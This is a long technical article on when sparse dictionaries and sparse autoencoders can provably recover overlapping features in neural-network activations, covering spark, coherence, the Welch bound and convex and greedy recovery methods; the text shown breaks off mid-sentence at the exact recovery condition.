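# When sparse dictionaries can provably recover overlapping features in neural networks

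## Activations as sums of a few feature directions

Sparse dictionary methods describe each data point as a sum of a few vectors from a large set called the dictionary. Engineers have long used them to compress images and to reconstruct signals from few measurements. Interpretability researchers use them to split a neural network's internal states into parts that a person can name, and since 2023 they have mostly done so with a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. The dictionary usually holds many more vectors than the data have dimensions, so the vectors overlap and the same internal state can be written as many different sums. Compressed sensing, a branch of applied mathematics, gives conditions under which only one of those sums is sparse and an efficient method finds it. It is harder to say how far these conditions apply to real language models, partly because the classical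 ones assume a known dictionary, and nobody has one in advance for a trained model.

### Activations and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls each number in a layer's output the activation of one neuron, so a layer of d neurons has a d-dimensional activation space. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole vector h of d numbers that a layer produces for one input. In a language model, a layer produces one such vector for every token, which is a word or piece of a word.

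A feature is a property of the input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines it as a function that assigns a number to a text. The number might measure whether the text is a question, whether its sentiment is positive, whether it is about dogs, or whether a number should come next. Features exist whether or not any network represents them. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a fixed direction in a layer's activation space, and the activation for a text is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in that text. The features may be complicated functions of the text, because the hypothesis only requires the step from strengths to activation to be linear.

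*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites older evidence from word embeddings (vectors that stand for single words), where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of additivity in an image network. The sum of the network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball came close to its activation for a picture showing both. Over ten such examples, the match was clearly better than a calibrated baseline in activation space, but no better in raw pixels. The test was small and combined two objects at a time, so it supports the hypothesis only for combinations of that kind.

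Garg and colleagues divide the hypothesis into two claims that many writers treat as one. Linear representation is the claim that activations are weighted sums of feature directions. Linear accessibility is the further claim that a linear probe, a single weighted sum of the d numbers in h, computes the strength of a feature to within a small error. A layer can satisfy linear representation without linear accessibility, and much of the theory of recovery concerns that case.

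### More features than dimensions

A d-dimensional space can have at most d directions that are all perpendicular to each other. In superposition, a d-dimensional layer represents more than d features, so some of their directions must overlap. Reading one feature then picks up traces of others, which researchers call interference.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rarely active features seldom interfere with each other, so letting them overlap adds little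 error. Elhage and colleagues expected features in real data to be similarly rare because, for example, most tokens in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King and most places in an image do not contain a dog's head.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a d-dimensional space can grow exponentially with d. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from which researchers extracted millions of interpretable features, far more than its activations have dimensions. This is a reason to take seriously the possibility that features outnumber dimensions (n > d). But the count doesn't measure how many features the model uses, because these features are directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, and whoever trains the autoencoder chooses how many directions it has.

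Researchers first proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but that explanation is now in dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the canonical examples were misread, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are taken separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These results concern neurons, but the recovery problem does not depend on neurons being polysemantic. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a simple reason to distinguish polysemantic neurons from overlapping features. If two perpendicular feature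 directions, each aligned with a neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions are still perpendicular. Features can also overlap in one part of a network while the neurons in another part are not polysemantic. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this pattern, with superposition in the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to) but not in the neurons of the layers that write to it. Whether feature directions overlap therefore remains an open question in the residual stream, where sparse autoencoders are often used.

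### The sparse linear model

Put as an equation, the hypothesis reads

h = Wx + e = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ + e.

Here h is the activation, a vector of d numbers. The dictionary W is a d × n matrix with n > d, and its columns w₁, …, wₙ are the feature directions, each of length one. The code x lists the n feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The set of non-zero positions in x is its support, and k is the largest number of features that can be active together. The vector e is noise, the part of the activation that the features do not account for. Many authors also require the strengths to be zero or positive, since a text can hardly be about dogs by a negative amount.

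Even if there is no noise and W is known, the equation h = Wx does not determine x. It imposes d conditions on n unknowns, and because n exceeds d, there are non-zero vectors z with Wz = 0. If x is a solution, so is x + tz for every number t. The solutions form a space of at least n − d dimensions, which is at least 3,100 for 3,200 features in 100 dimensions.

Sparsity can reduce the possible codes for h to one. If two different codes with at most k active features each produce the same h, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and W sends it to zero. So if W sends no non-zero vector with at most 2k non-zero entries to zero, h can have only one code with k or fewer active features. Whether W has this property depends on how its directions overlap. Coherence, the largest overlap between any two directions, partly measures this. Even a unique code still has to be found. With 20 of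 3,200 features active, there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ possible sets of active features, too many to try one by one.

### Three directions at 120 degrees

The smallest interesting case fits in a plane. Take d = 2 and n = 3, with directions

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Any two of the three directions meet at 120 degrees and have inner product −1/2. Shi and colleagues pair this dictionary with the decoder ReLU(Wᵀh), which takes the inner product of h with each direction and replaces negative values with zero. When only feature 1 is active, at strength t, the inner products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the decoder recovers (t, 0, 0) exactly at any strength. By symmetry, the same holds for features 2 and 3.

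| Code x | Activation h | Readout ReLU(Wᵀh) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | exact |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1/2, √3/2) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | right features, half strength |
| (3, 1, 0) | (5/2, √3/2) | (5/2, 0, 0) | feature 2 lost |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | same as silence |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | exact |

The three directions add up to zero, so the activation is the zero vector both when all three features are equally active and when none is. No decoder can tell these two cases apart, because its input is the same in both.

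The rows with two active features fail for another reason: h contains enough information to recover the code, but the ReLU readout does not extract it. In this dictionary the only vectors z with Wz = 0 are the multiples of (1, 1, 1), so any two codes that produce the same h differ by a constant added to every entry. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red with code (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with code (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point of the plane. If strengths cannot be negative and at most two features are active, the smallest entry must be zero, which fixes the constant and leaves exactly one code. A decoder can therefore recover the code by multiplying Wᵀh by 2/3 and then subtracting the smallest entry from all three. For (1, 1, 0), the first step gives (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) and the second gives (1, 1, 0).

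The ban on negative strengths also matters here. Without it, w₁ + w₂ = −w₃ would mean that features 1 and 2, each at strength 1, produce the same activation as feature 3 at strength −1, so even with only two active features, we couldn't always tell which ones were active.

Compressed sensing studies the general form of this problem, which is recovering a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than it has entries. Elhage and colleagues noted the connection when they introduced their toy models in 2022, and listed how their setup differed. Compressed sensing solves an optimisation problem for each vector, while their network used one linear step and a ReLU. Sparsity in compressed sensing is the number of non-zero entries, but they defined it by the probability that an entry is zero. Compressed sensing also requires a measurement matrix with suitable properties, whereas their network learned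 its own and often ignored some features to make others easier to recover.

### Sparse autoencoders and three separate goals

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer, trained to reconstruct activations from a sparse code. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe the standard design in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a sparsifying function to give an estimated code x̂. This function may be ReLU, a version of ReLU with learned thresholds (JumpReLU), or a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries (TopK). The decoder multiplies x̂ by a second matrix and adds another bias to give the reconstructed activation ĥ. The columns of the decoder matrix are the SAE's estimates of the feature directions. In the basic version, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² +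 λ‖x̂‖₁, where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second penalises the sum of the absolute values in the code, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Other versions fix the number of active entries directly. For the open language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 learned directions, 32 for every dimension of the activation. The encoder makes a single pass, much like the ReLU readout above, and has related limits.

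People ask three different things of such a method, and success at one is easily mistaken for success at another.

*Reconstruction* means producing a ĥ close to h. This is a weak requirement on its own, because the d coordinate axes reconstruct every activation perfectly, with up to d of them active at once, even if the axes don't correspond to meaningful features.

*Code recovery*, the subject of the classical theorems of compressed sensing, means finding x from h when W is known. Whether it succeeds depends on the dictionary, the decoder and the codes that occur. Shi and colleagues work out a case with two features in one dimension, where h = x₁ − x₂ and each feature is independently present with probability p. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². At p = 1% it explains about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear readout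 explains half, however small p is. No decoder can have a worst-case guarantee here, one that covers every code with two active features, because the two cancel. A typical-case guarantee, which allows rare failures when codes come from a stated distribution, is possible.

*Dictionary recovery* means finding W from a large sample of activations. At best, it finds W up to order, sign and scale, because the data stay the same if we renumber the features or double a direction while halving its strengths. Apart from these harmless ambiguities, quite different dictionaries may fit the same data about equally well.

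Experiments on synthetic data, where the researcher chooses W and hides it from the SAE, show that an SAE can explain most of the variance in the activations while recovering few of the true feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of these three, BatchTopK, matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them for the most frequent features.

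A better fit than 67% reconstruction might still have missed the features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) reports 200 training runs on synthetic data in which some features occur only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the full dictionary. The typical true direction had a cosine of only 0.5–0.7 with its closest learned direction, below the 0.95 threshold for recovery. The learned codes were also about ten times denser than the true ones, which helps to explain how the wrong directions could reconstruct the data so well.

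In these experiments, a "true feature" is a column of the W that generated the data. The recovery theorems need this definition, and it allows *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, to score recovery of the directions separately from reconstruction. For a trained language model, the sparse linear model is a hypothesis, and there is no known W to compare the learned directions with. The definition of "feature" is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last without committing to it.

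Researchers rely on proxies, such as whether a language model can describe when a learned feature is active, or whether editing the feature changes the network's output as expected. Korznikov and colleagues tested these proxies on real activations by training SAEs with directions or activation patterns held at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A good score on such measures is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the network uses.

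## How overlap is measured and when a sparse explanation is unique

If W maps no non-zero vector with 2k or fewer non-zero entries to zero, then an activation h = Wx has only one code with k or fewer active features. Three measures computed from the columns of W give limits on k for which this condition is guaranteed to hold. Spark gives the exact limit, but computing it by checking sets of columns one by one is infeasible for a large dictionary. Mutual coherence takes seconds to compute but gives a much lower limit. Cumulative coherence gives a limit between the two.

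### Spark and the exact limit on k

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero with weights that are not all zero. The three directions at 120 degrees have spark 3, because no two of them are parallel but all three add up to zero. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1.

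Each activation has at most one code with k or fewer active features if and only if k is less than half the dictionary's spark. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, credits this result to Donoho and Elad and to Gribonval and Nielsen.

1. If W sends a non-zero vector z to zero, the columns of W at the non-zero entries of z are linearly dependent, so there are at least as many of them as the spark. If k is less than half the spark, z therefore has more than 2k non-zero entries, and W meets the condition for a unique code.
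2. Conversely, suppose the spark is at most 2k. Take a smallest dependent set of columns, with weights that make the sum zero, and split it into two groups of at most k columns. The weights of the first group form one code, and the weights of the second group, with their signs reversed, form another. Both produce the same activation.

The theorem also lets us check individual codes. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) points out that a code with fewer active features than half the spark must be the sparsest one, whatever method produced it. In most combinatorial problems, by contrast, we can check only that no small change improves a proposed solution.

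Step 2 may produce negative strengths. If strengths cannot be negative, uniqueness fails only when some non-zero z with Wz = 0 has at most k positive entries and at most k negative ones. Codes with two active features are therefore unique for the directions at 120 degrees, although the spark guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one. The classical theorems don't take signs into account, so their limits on the number of active features can be stricter than necessary when features are never negative.

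If we draw the directions independently from a Gaussian distribution, the spark is d + 1 with probability one. In 768 dimensions, every code with up to 384 active features is therefore unique. We cannot assume this for a trained dictionary, and checking it takes a lot of computation. We would have to examine roughly 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 directions to confirm by brute force that a dictionary of 4,096 directions has a spark above 80.

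Spark also doesn't measure how close directions are to being linearly dependent. Two directions with a cosine of 0.999 are linearly independent, so they need not lower the spark. But replacing one with the other, at strength 1, moves the activation by only 0.045, and a little noise could hide the difference. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, observe that finding sparse representations is generally unstable under noise. They prove stability only when the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has favourable structure.

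### From overlap to uniqueness

Mutual coherence is the largest absolute cosine between two different feature directions:

μ = max |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| over all i ≠ j.

For 4,096 directions this means checking about 8.4 million pairs, which a computer does in a moment. Because μ depends on the worst pair alone, Tropp calls it a "blunt instrument" and adds a second measure. Cumulative coherence, also called the Babel function, is the largest total overlap between one direction and any m others:

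μ₁(m) = max Σ |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩|, where j runs over m directions other than i.

To compute the cumulative coherence, we add up each direction's m largest overlaps with the other directions and take the highest total. It equals the coherence μ when m = 1 and is never more than mμ.

Both measures give lower bounds on the spark:

1. Take a smallest dependent set of p columns, so that p is the spark, with weights z₁, …, zₚ that make the sum zero. Let zᵢ be the weight with the largest absolute value.
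2. Take the inner product of the sum with wᵢ. Since wᵢ has length one, zᵢ = −Σ zⱼ⟨wⱼ, wᵢ⟩, where j runs over the other p − 1 columns.
3. No zⱼ is larger than zᵢ in absolute value. Dividing by |zᵢ| therefore gives Σ |⟨wⱼ, wᵢ⟩| ≥ 1, and so μ₁(p − 1) ≥ 1.
4. Each overlap is at most μ, so (p − 1)μ ≥ 1. The spark p is at least 1 + 1/μ.

A direction can cancel against others only if its overlaps with them total at least one, so when the overlaps are small, it takes many directions to reach that total. Bruckstein et al. and Tropp prove the same bound with Gershgorin's theorem, which locates the eigenvalues of a matrix from the sizes of its entries.

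Together with the spark theorem, this bound gives the standard certificate. Every code with at most k active features is unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ), or equivalently μ < 1/(2k − 1).

The sharper version of the condition is μ₁(2k − 1) < 1. According to Tropp's *The Sparsity Gap* (2010), Donoho and Huo proved the coherence condition for dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases (sets of d perpendicular directions). In *Sparse representations in unions of bases* (2003), Gribonval and Nielsen extended it to every dictionary, and Donoho and Elad derived it from the more general result about spark.

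*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) used coherence to explain why an early relative of the TopK autoencoder works, but it omitted the factor of one half and gave the condition as k ≤ 1 + 1/μ. For the directions at 120 degrees, where μ = 1/2, that condition would allow three active features, but we have seen that three equally active features produce the same activation as none.

### Four small dictionaries

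Four examples show how the measures differ.

- *One near-duplicate pair.* Take the five coordinate axes in five dimensions and add the direction (0.96, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14), which nearly repeats the first axis.
- *Many slight overlaps.* Take six directions in five dimensions pointing to the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of the triangle at 120 degrees. Every pair has cosine −0.2.
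- *Two bases.* Take the four axes in four dimensions and add ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1).
- *Decaying overlaps.* Tropp constructs an infinite sequence of directions in an infinite-dimensional space, in which directions j places apart have cosine βʲ. Here β = 0.2.

| Dictionary | μ | μ₁(3) | Spark | Largest k certified by μ | Largest k that is in fact safe |
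|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One near-duplicate pair | 0.96 | 1.24 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Many slight overlaps | 0.2 | 0.6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Two bases | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Decaying overlaps | 0.2 | 0.44 | none | 2 | any |

The first two dictionaries have very different coherence but the same spark. The new direction in the first has a non-zero component along every axis, so a weighted sum of the directions can cancel to zero only if it uses all six. Coherence depends only on the near-duplicate pair, so the coherence bound guarantees a unique explanation for just one active feature, even though explanations with two are also unique. For the simplex, the coherence bound is exact.

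The simplex and the decaying sequence have the same coherence, so the coherence certificate gives the same guarantee for both. In the simplex, five overlaps add up to one. In the decaying sequence, each direction overlaps noticeably with its two neighbours but very little with the rest, so the total stays below 0.5. Cumulative coherence therefore certifies codes of any finite size for the decaying sequence. A dictionary with more than d features in d dimensions cannot have a guarantee for every code size, because any d + 1 of its directions are linearly dependent, which forces μ₁(d) to be at least one.

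With the two bases, uniqueness fails at k = 2. The vector (1, 1, 0, 0) is the sum of the first two axes and also the sum of ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, 1, −1, −1). Every feature in both sums has strength +1, so banning negative strengths doesn't make the explanation unique.

### The Welch bound and the square-root ceiling

When n is larger than d, the overlaps cannot all be arbitrarily small. The Welch bound is a lower limit on the coherence of n directions in d dimensions. In *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, Strohmer and Heath outline a proof based on the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix G = WᵀW, whose entries are the inner products of all pairs of directions.

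1. The diagonal of G consists of n ones, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most d of them are non-zero, because W has only d rows.
2. If d numbers add up to n, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to n/d. The squared eigenvalues therefore add up to at least n²/d.
3. The squared eigenvalues of G also add up to the sum of its squared entries. There are n ones on the diagonal and n(n − 1) entries off it, none larger than μ in absolute value. Hence n + n(n − 1)μ² ≥ n²/d.
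4. Solving for μ gives

μ ≥ √[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))].

Equality requires every pair of directions to have the same absolute cosine and all d non-zero eigenvalues to be equal. Such a dictionary is an equiangular tight frame. With real numbers, one can exist only if n is at most d(d + 1)/2, and even then it may not. Strohmer and Heath give the example of five directions in three dimensions, where the bound is 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 but the lowest possible coherence is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45.

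As n grows with d fixed, the bound rises towards 1/√d, so the maximum number of active features the certificate can cover falls towards ½(1 + √d). With only twice as many features as dimensions, this maximum is already below ½(1 + √(2d)). Once n is at least 2d, coherence therefore can't certify more than about √d active features, even with the best arrangement of directions.

Cumulative coherence is subject to the same ceiling. Step 3 implies that at least one direction has squared overlaps totalling n/d − 1 or more. If m² < n − 1, the sum of that direction's m largest overlaps is smallest when all its overlaps are equal. μ₁(m) is therefore at least m times the Welch bound, so uneven overlaps cannot improve the best possible certificate.

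The ceiling is partly a real limit, not just a weakness of the proof. Tropp gives the example of the Dirac comb, a signal that is both a sum of √d isolated spikes and a sum of √d sine waves. The two bases in the table above are a small version of it with real numbers. In 1,024 dimensions, the same construction combines the 1,024 axes with 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions whose entries are all ±1/32. No two directions have a cosine above 1/32, yet some activations have two codes with 32 active features each and no feature in common. So a theorem that uses only coherence cannot guarantee uniqueness at k = 32 for dictionaries with this coherence.

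The general certificate guarantees uniqueness here for up to 16 active features, but a coherence bound that also uses the fact that the dictionary consists of two bases can cover more. Gribonval and Nielsen proved that the spark of a union of L orthonormal bases is at least (1 + 1/(L − 1))/μ, where μ is the coherence. For two bases, this is 2/μ, which covers up to 31 active features here. *An Open Problem on Sparse Representations in Unions of Bases* (Shen, 2021) constructs dictionaries showing that such bounds are tight.

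### What coherence certifies at language-model sizes

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on two language models, Pythia-160M, which has 768-dimensional activations, and Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304-dimensional activations. They used dictionaries of three sizes, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact sizes as 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 directions. Nobody knows how many features the models have, but these sizes are reasonable stand-ins for n.

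| d | n | Directions | Coherence | Largest k certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 4,096 | best possible | 0.033 | 15 |
| 768 | 4,096 | random | about 0.19 | 3 |
| 768 | 65,536 | best possible | 0.036 | 14 |
| 2,304 | 16,384 | best possible | 0.019 | 26 |
| 2,304 | 16,384 | random | about 0.12 | 4 |
| 2,304 | 65,536 | best possible | 0.020 | 24 |

The "best possible" rows use the Welch bound, so 15 is the highest possible limit for any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, and perhaps no dictionary reaches it. Uncertainty about the number of features, n, matters little because sixteen times as many would lower this limit only from 15 to 14.

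Random directions do much worse because coherence depends on the worst of millions of pairs. In 768 dimensions, a typical pair has an absolute cosine below 0.04, but the largest of 8.4 million is about 0.19. The certificate for k = 3 requires a coherence below 0.2, and the worst pair reaches 0.2 in roughly one random draw in six. Cumulative coherence still certifies k = 3 in nearly all of those draws, because one pair with a high cosine adds little to a total over five directions.

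A single pair of features with a cosine of 1/3 or more reduces the coherence certificate to k = 1, even if every other pair is perpendicular or nearly so. Features with related meanings might well overlap this much, but their overlap in trained models has to be measured. Cumulative coherence is less sensitive to a single large overlap. If one pair has a cosine of 0.5 and no other overlap exceeds 0.033, the largest total overlap between one feature and 15 others is at most 0.5 + 14 × 0.033 ≈ 0.96. This is below one, which certifies k = 8. For k = 9, the total could exceed one.

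Practitioners use larger values of k than any of these. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) compares autoencoders with about 16,000 directions at k = 40, 80, 160 and 320. Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 active features as typical, and *SynthSAEBench* reports results for 15 to 45. For k = 40, the certificate needs a coherence below 1/79, or about 0.013. With eight features per dimension, the Welch bound rules out a coherence that low in fewer than about 5,460 dimensions, and random directions would need more than 300,000 dimensions to reach it.

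The true gap may be wider than this comparison suggests, because the sparsity quoted for some designs, including JumpReLU, is an average over tokens, while a worst-case guarantee must cover the densest code. It may also be narrower, because an autoencoder's k is a training choice and need not match the number of features active in the model, as Plascencia's synthetic experiments showed.

### When the certificate fails

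The coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a code may still be unique when k is too large to meet it. For random directions in 768 dimensions, coherence guarantees uniqueness for up to three active features, while the spark guarantees it for up to 384. Codes with 40 active features are therefore unique, although they far exceed the coherence bound. Adding another random direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with one of the others lowers the coherence bound to one active feature but, with probability one, leaves the spark unchanged.

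A low certificate can also be correct. Suppose the directions for "dog" and "young" are perpendicular, and the direction for "puppy" is exactly their sum, scaled to length one. The cosine between "puppy" and "dog" is about 0.71. The three directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3, and an activation for "puppy" alone has a second code in which "dog" and "young" are both active. A dictionary with the same coherence but no such exact relation could have a spark of d + 1, so we can't tell the two kinds apart from μ alone.

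An autoencoder that reconstructs its data well does not necessarily have a dictionary with low coherence. Makhzani and Frey proved that their encoder selects the right features when coherence is low enough, then argued that a trained autoencoder's dictionary must have low coherence because it reconstructs its data well. Their theorem does not support this conclusion, because low coherence is sufficient but not necessary for the encoder to select the right features, and good reconstruction does not show that it has selected them.

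Typical-case guarantees cover more than √d active features because they exclude coincidences such as the Dirac comb. Tropp fixes a linearly independent set of s active directions and draws their strengths from a continuous distribution. With probability one, any other code for the same vector that shares none of these s features has more than √s/μ − s active features. At the lowest possible coherence for 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, any such alternative to a code with 40 active features has at least 155. Codes that reuse some of the features are harder to exclude, but another of Tropp's bounds shows that any other code with 40 active features must share at least 39 of them with the original.

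These figures depend on very low coherence. At 0.19, the value for random directions, neither bound gives a guarantee for 40 active features. Tropp also describes a result that tolerates much higher coherence, of order 1/log n, if the dictionary is a tight frame and the set of active features is also random. It covers codes with up to about d/log n active features, but the constant is unspecified, so it gives no definite number for 768 dimensions. The assumption of continuous strengths matters too, because codes whose entries are all 0 or 1, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse, can produce the coincidences that continuous strengths avoid. The two rival codes in 1,024 dimensions are of this kind.

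Low coherence has a further benefit that high spark lacks, which is some protection against noise. Tropp shows that for any code z with at most m non-zero entries, the squared length of Wz is at least 1 − μ₁(m − 1) times that of z. Suppose two codes with at most k active features each reproduce h to within an error of length ε. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and its length is therefore at most

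2ε / √(1 − (2k − 1)μ).

With the lowest possible coherence in 768 dimensions, this bound is about 3.2ε for k = 10 and 8.4ε for k = 15. At k = 16 the expression under the root is negative, so the bound no longer applies. When k is well below 16, an approximate code is close to the true one, provided the true code is equally sparse. Finding such a code without trying every set of features is a separate problem.

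## Convex and greedy recovery when overlap is small

Practical methods for finding a sparse code avoid trying every set of features. Convex methods minimise a simpler quantity that tends to be small when the code is sparse. Greedy methods add one feature direction at a time, choosing the one that best matches the part of the activation not yet explained. Both take the dictionary W as given. When its directions overlap little enough, both find the exact code, and coherence gives the same limit on k for each. With more overlap, they can return different codes for the same activation that each reproduce it perfectly.

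### Basis pursuit and the Lasso

Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, set out the best-known convex method. Basis pursuit picks, among all codes that reproduce h, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values:

minimise |x₁| + … + |xₙ| subject to Wx = h.

The three directions at 120 degrees show why this sum favours sparse codes. The codes for h = (1, 0) are (1 + t, t, t) for every number t. The sum of absolute values is smallest at t = 0, which gives (1, 0, 0). The sum of squares is smallest at t = −1/3, which gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). This code uses all three features because squaring penalises one large strength more than several small ones.

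Basis pursuit is a linear programme, a type of problem for which reliable solvers exist:

1. Write each strength as xᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are zero or positive.
2. Minimise the total of all the uᵢ and vᵢ, subject to W(u − v) = h.
3. Subtract v from u to get the code.

If strengths cannot be negative, we drop v, which can change the answer. For h = w₁ + w₂ in the same dictionary, ordinary basis pursuit returns feature 3 at strength −1, because the absolute strengths in that code sum to 1, compared with 2 for (1, 1, 0). The non-negative version returns (1, 1, 0).

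Basis pursuit reproduces h exactly, including any noise in it. The Lasso is a version that tolerates some error:

minimise ½‖h − Wx‖² + λ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

A basic sparse autoencoder minimises almost the same expression in training, but the Lasso solves for each activation separately and keeps W fixed. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, apply it to language-model activations as an alternative to a trained encoder. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves the Lasso by starting from x = 0 and repeating three steps:

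1. Compute the residual r = h − Wx, the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained.
2. Add ηWᵀr to x, where η is a step size.
3. Move every entry of x towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero.

The standard convergence proof requires η to be at most the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. That eigenvalue is at least n/d, by the eigenvalue count in the proof of the Welch bound, so η can be at most d/n, or 1/7 for a dictionary with seven features per dimension. FISTA, a variant that adds momentum, usually needs far fewer steps.

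The penalty also pulls the estimated strengths towards zero. If the active directions are perpendicular and no other feature enters the code, each strength is too small by λ. A least-squares refit on the selected features removes this bias.

### Matching pursuit and OMP

Matching pursuit starts with an empty code and the residual r = h. It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the inner product of r with every feature direction.
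2. Choose the direction whose inner product is largest in absolute value.
3. Add that inner product to the strength of the chosen feature, and subtract the same multiple of its direction from r.
4. Stop after a set number of steps, or when r is short enough.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) build an autoencoder around matching pursuit in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. They note that the residual never grows and that after each step it is perpendicular to the direction just chosen. It does not necessarily stay perpendicular to earlier choices, so matching pursuit may return to the same direction many times.

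Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) chooses directions by the same rule, but in step 3 it refits the strengths of all the features chosen so far by least squares. This makes the residual perpendicular to every chosen direction, so OMP never chooses a direction twice and its residual reaches zero after at most d steps. OMP never removes a direction, so an early mistake uses up one of the k places in the code.

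A more careful method, orthogonal least squares (OLS), tries adding each remaining direction and keeps the one that leaves the smallest residual after refitting. Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011), in *Sparse recovery conditions for Orthogonal Least Squares*, point out that at each step OMP solves one least-squares problem, while OLS solves one for every direction not yet chosen.

### Cost per activation

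Comparing one activation with every feature direction takes d × n multiplications, about as many as a sparse autoencoder's encoder needs. For Gemma-2-2B (d = 2,304) and a dictionary of n = 16,384 directions, that is about 38 million. The other figures below are estimates for the same sizes with k = 40.

| Method | Multiplications per activation |
|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | 38 million |
| Matching pursuit or OMP, 40 steps | 1.5 billion |
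| OMP with stored overlaps, 40 steps | 50 million |
| Lasso by ISTA, 100 steps | 4–8 billion |
| Basis pursuit by an interior-point solver | over 40 billion for each solver step |

The saving in the third row comes from computing the inner products of all pairs of directions in advance, so that OMP can update its comparisons without going back to the d-dimensional vectors. The stored table has 268 million entries and takes up about one gigabyte, but for 65,536 directions it would take up about 17 gigabytes.

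An interior-point solver requires a lot of computation because each step builds and solves a system of d equations that depends on all n directions. Kunis and Rauhut (2006), in *Random Sampling of Sparse Trigonometric Polynomials II*, also found that basis pursuit was usually much slower than greedy methods, though on a different recovery problem. Any of these methods is practical for a few thousand activations, but the difference between 38 million and several billion multiplications matters a great deal when researchers train large autoencoders on billions of tokens.

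### The exact recovery condition

In 2004 Tropp found a single condition under which OMP and basis pursuit both succeed. Let S be the support of the true code, and suppose that the active directions, those in S, are linearly independent. Take any direction wⱼ outside S and project it onto the span of the active ones. The projection is a weighted sum of active directions, Σ cᵢwᵢ, with exactly one choice of coefficients cᵢ. The exact recovery condition is that

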